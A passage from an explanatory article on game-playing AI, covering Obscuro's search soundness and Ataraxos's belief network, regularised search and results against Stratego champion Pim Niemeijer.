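Zhang and Sandholm proved that their way of growing the tree would eventually find an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. The proof does not cover the whole program, because Obscuro leaves out positions that could affect the right decision. They describe the method as "not always game-theoretically sound" but often sound in practice. Stockfish's evaluations are also a theoretical weakness, because they give each position a single value, the shortcut that failed in rock-paper-scissors with double stakes.

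Obscuro also plays better when it randomises less. It scored 70.2% against a version that could mix its moves more freely. But randomising less makes it more predictable, as with Libratus's blueprint.

### Ataraxos: guessing the hidden pieces

For years, the strongest Stratego programs did not use search. Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that game-tree search was "not sufficiently scalable for Stratego" when it introduced DeepNash, which learned entirely through self-play. DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego site, but lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

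Ataraxos, by Sokota and colleagues, uses search. The paper on it appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026, as Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. The program first learns to arrange and move its pieces through self-play. A separate *belief network* then learns from those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces.

The belief network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones, so it does not need a list of 10^33 probabilities. With 12 types of piece and at most 40 hidden pieces, one complete prediction requires at most 480 probabilities. Predicting each piece independently would be simpler, but could produce an army with two Flags or none.

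Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible armies for the opponent. For every move it is considering, it plays the game forward from these samples, using its own move network for both sides, and averages the network's values for the positions it reaches. In the match described below, it used 1,000 playouts, each 40 moves deep, counting both players' moves. This took about 1.3 seconds per move on one Nvidia H100.

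The program then adjusts its strategy for the current decision only. If *q*(*a*) is the estimated value of move *a*, the new strategy π maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,q(a)-0.02\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{net}})-0.002\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first penalty keeps the strategy close to the move network's strategy, π_net, and the smaller one keeps it from moving too far from random play, π₀.

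Suppose there are two moves, equally likely under both π_net and π₀, and the playouts value one of them 0.02 higher. Ataraxos then plays the better move about 71% of the time. Without the first penalty, it would do so more than 99.99% of the time, even though such a small difference could come from errors in its own network. Sokota and colleagues tested what happens without that penalty:

| Version | Rating (Elo) |
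|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with guesses that assume a random opponent | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 1,733 |

The first two versions differ by 123 points, a lead that normally corresponds to a score of about 67%. Sokota and colleagues warn that such ratings are imperfect in Stratego, but the results suggest that most of the program's strength comes from self-play. Self-play alone can be enough in other games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program without search that beat the two strongest human players of a real-time strategy game.

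Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

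The same techniques worked in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player. There Niemeijer lost to the network alone 26–21 with three draws, then to the version with search 31–14 with five draws, although he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent.

Ataraxos gives up the protection of safe re-solving. It sets no limit on what the opponent can gain with each possible arrangement, and its guesses are based on the assumption that the opponent plays as it would. An opponent who arranges or moves their pieces differently could mislead it, much as player 1 could exploit unsafe solving in Coin Toss. Niemeijer did not manage to do this in 20 games, but that doesn't put an upper limit on the program's exploitability. More computing time won't remove this weakness either, because the search imitates a single training update, which limits how much it can improve the strategy.

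### What a depth limit leaves unchanged

The number of information sets in a poker search is the number of public states in its tree multiplied by the number of private hands. A depth limit reduces only the number of public states. Li and Huang's largest HUNL search had 853 public states and about 2 million information sets. A tree with the same number of public states in Stratego, which has 10^33 possibilities per player, would have 1.7 × 10^36 information sets.

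HUNL has the opposite problem, with few enough private hands to list but 10^151 betting sequences. Guessing the hands with a belief network would save little and would not reduce the number of betting sequences.
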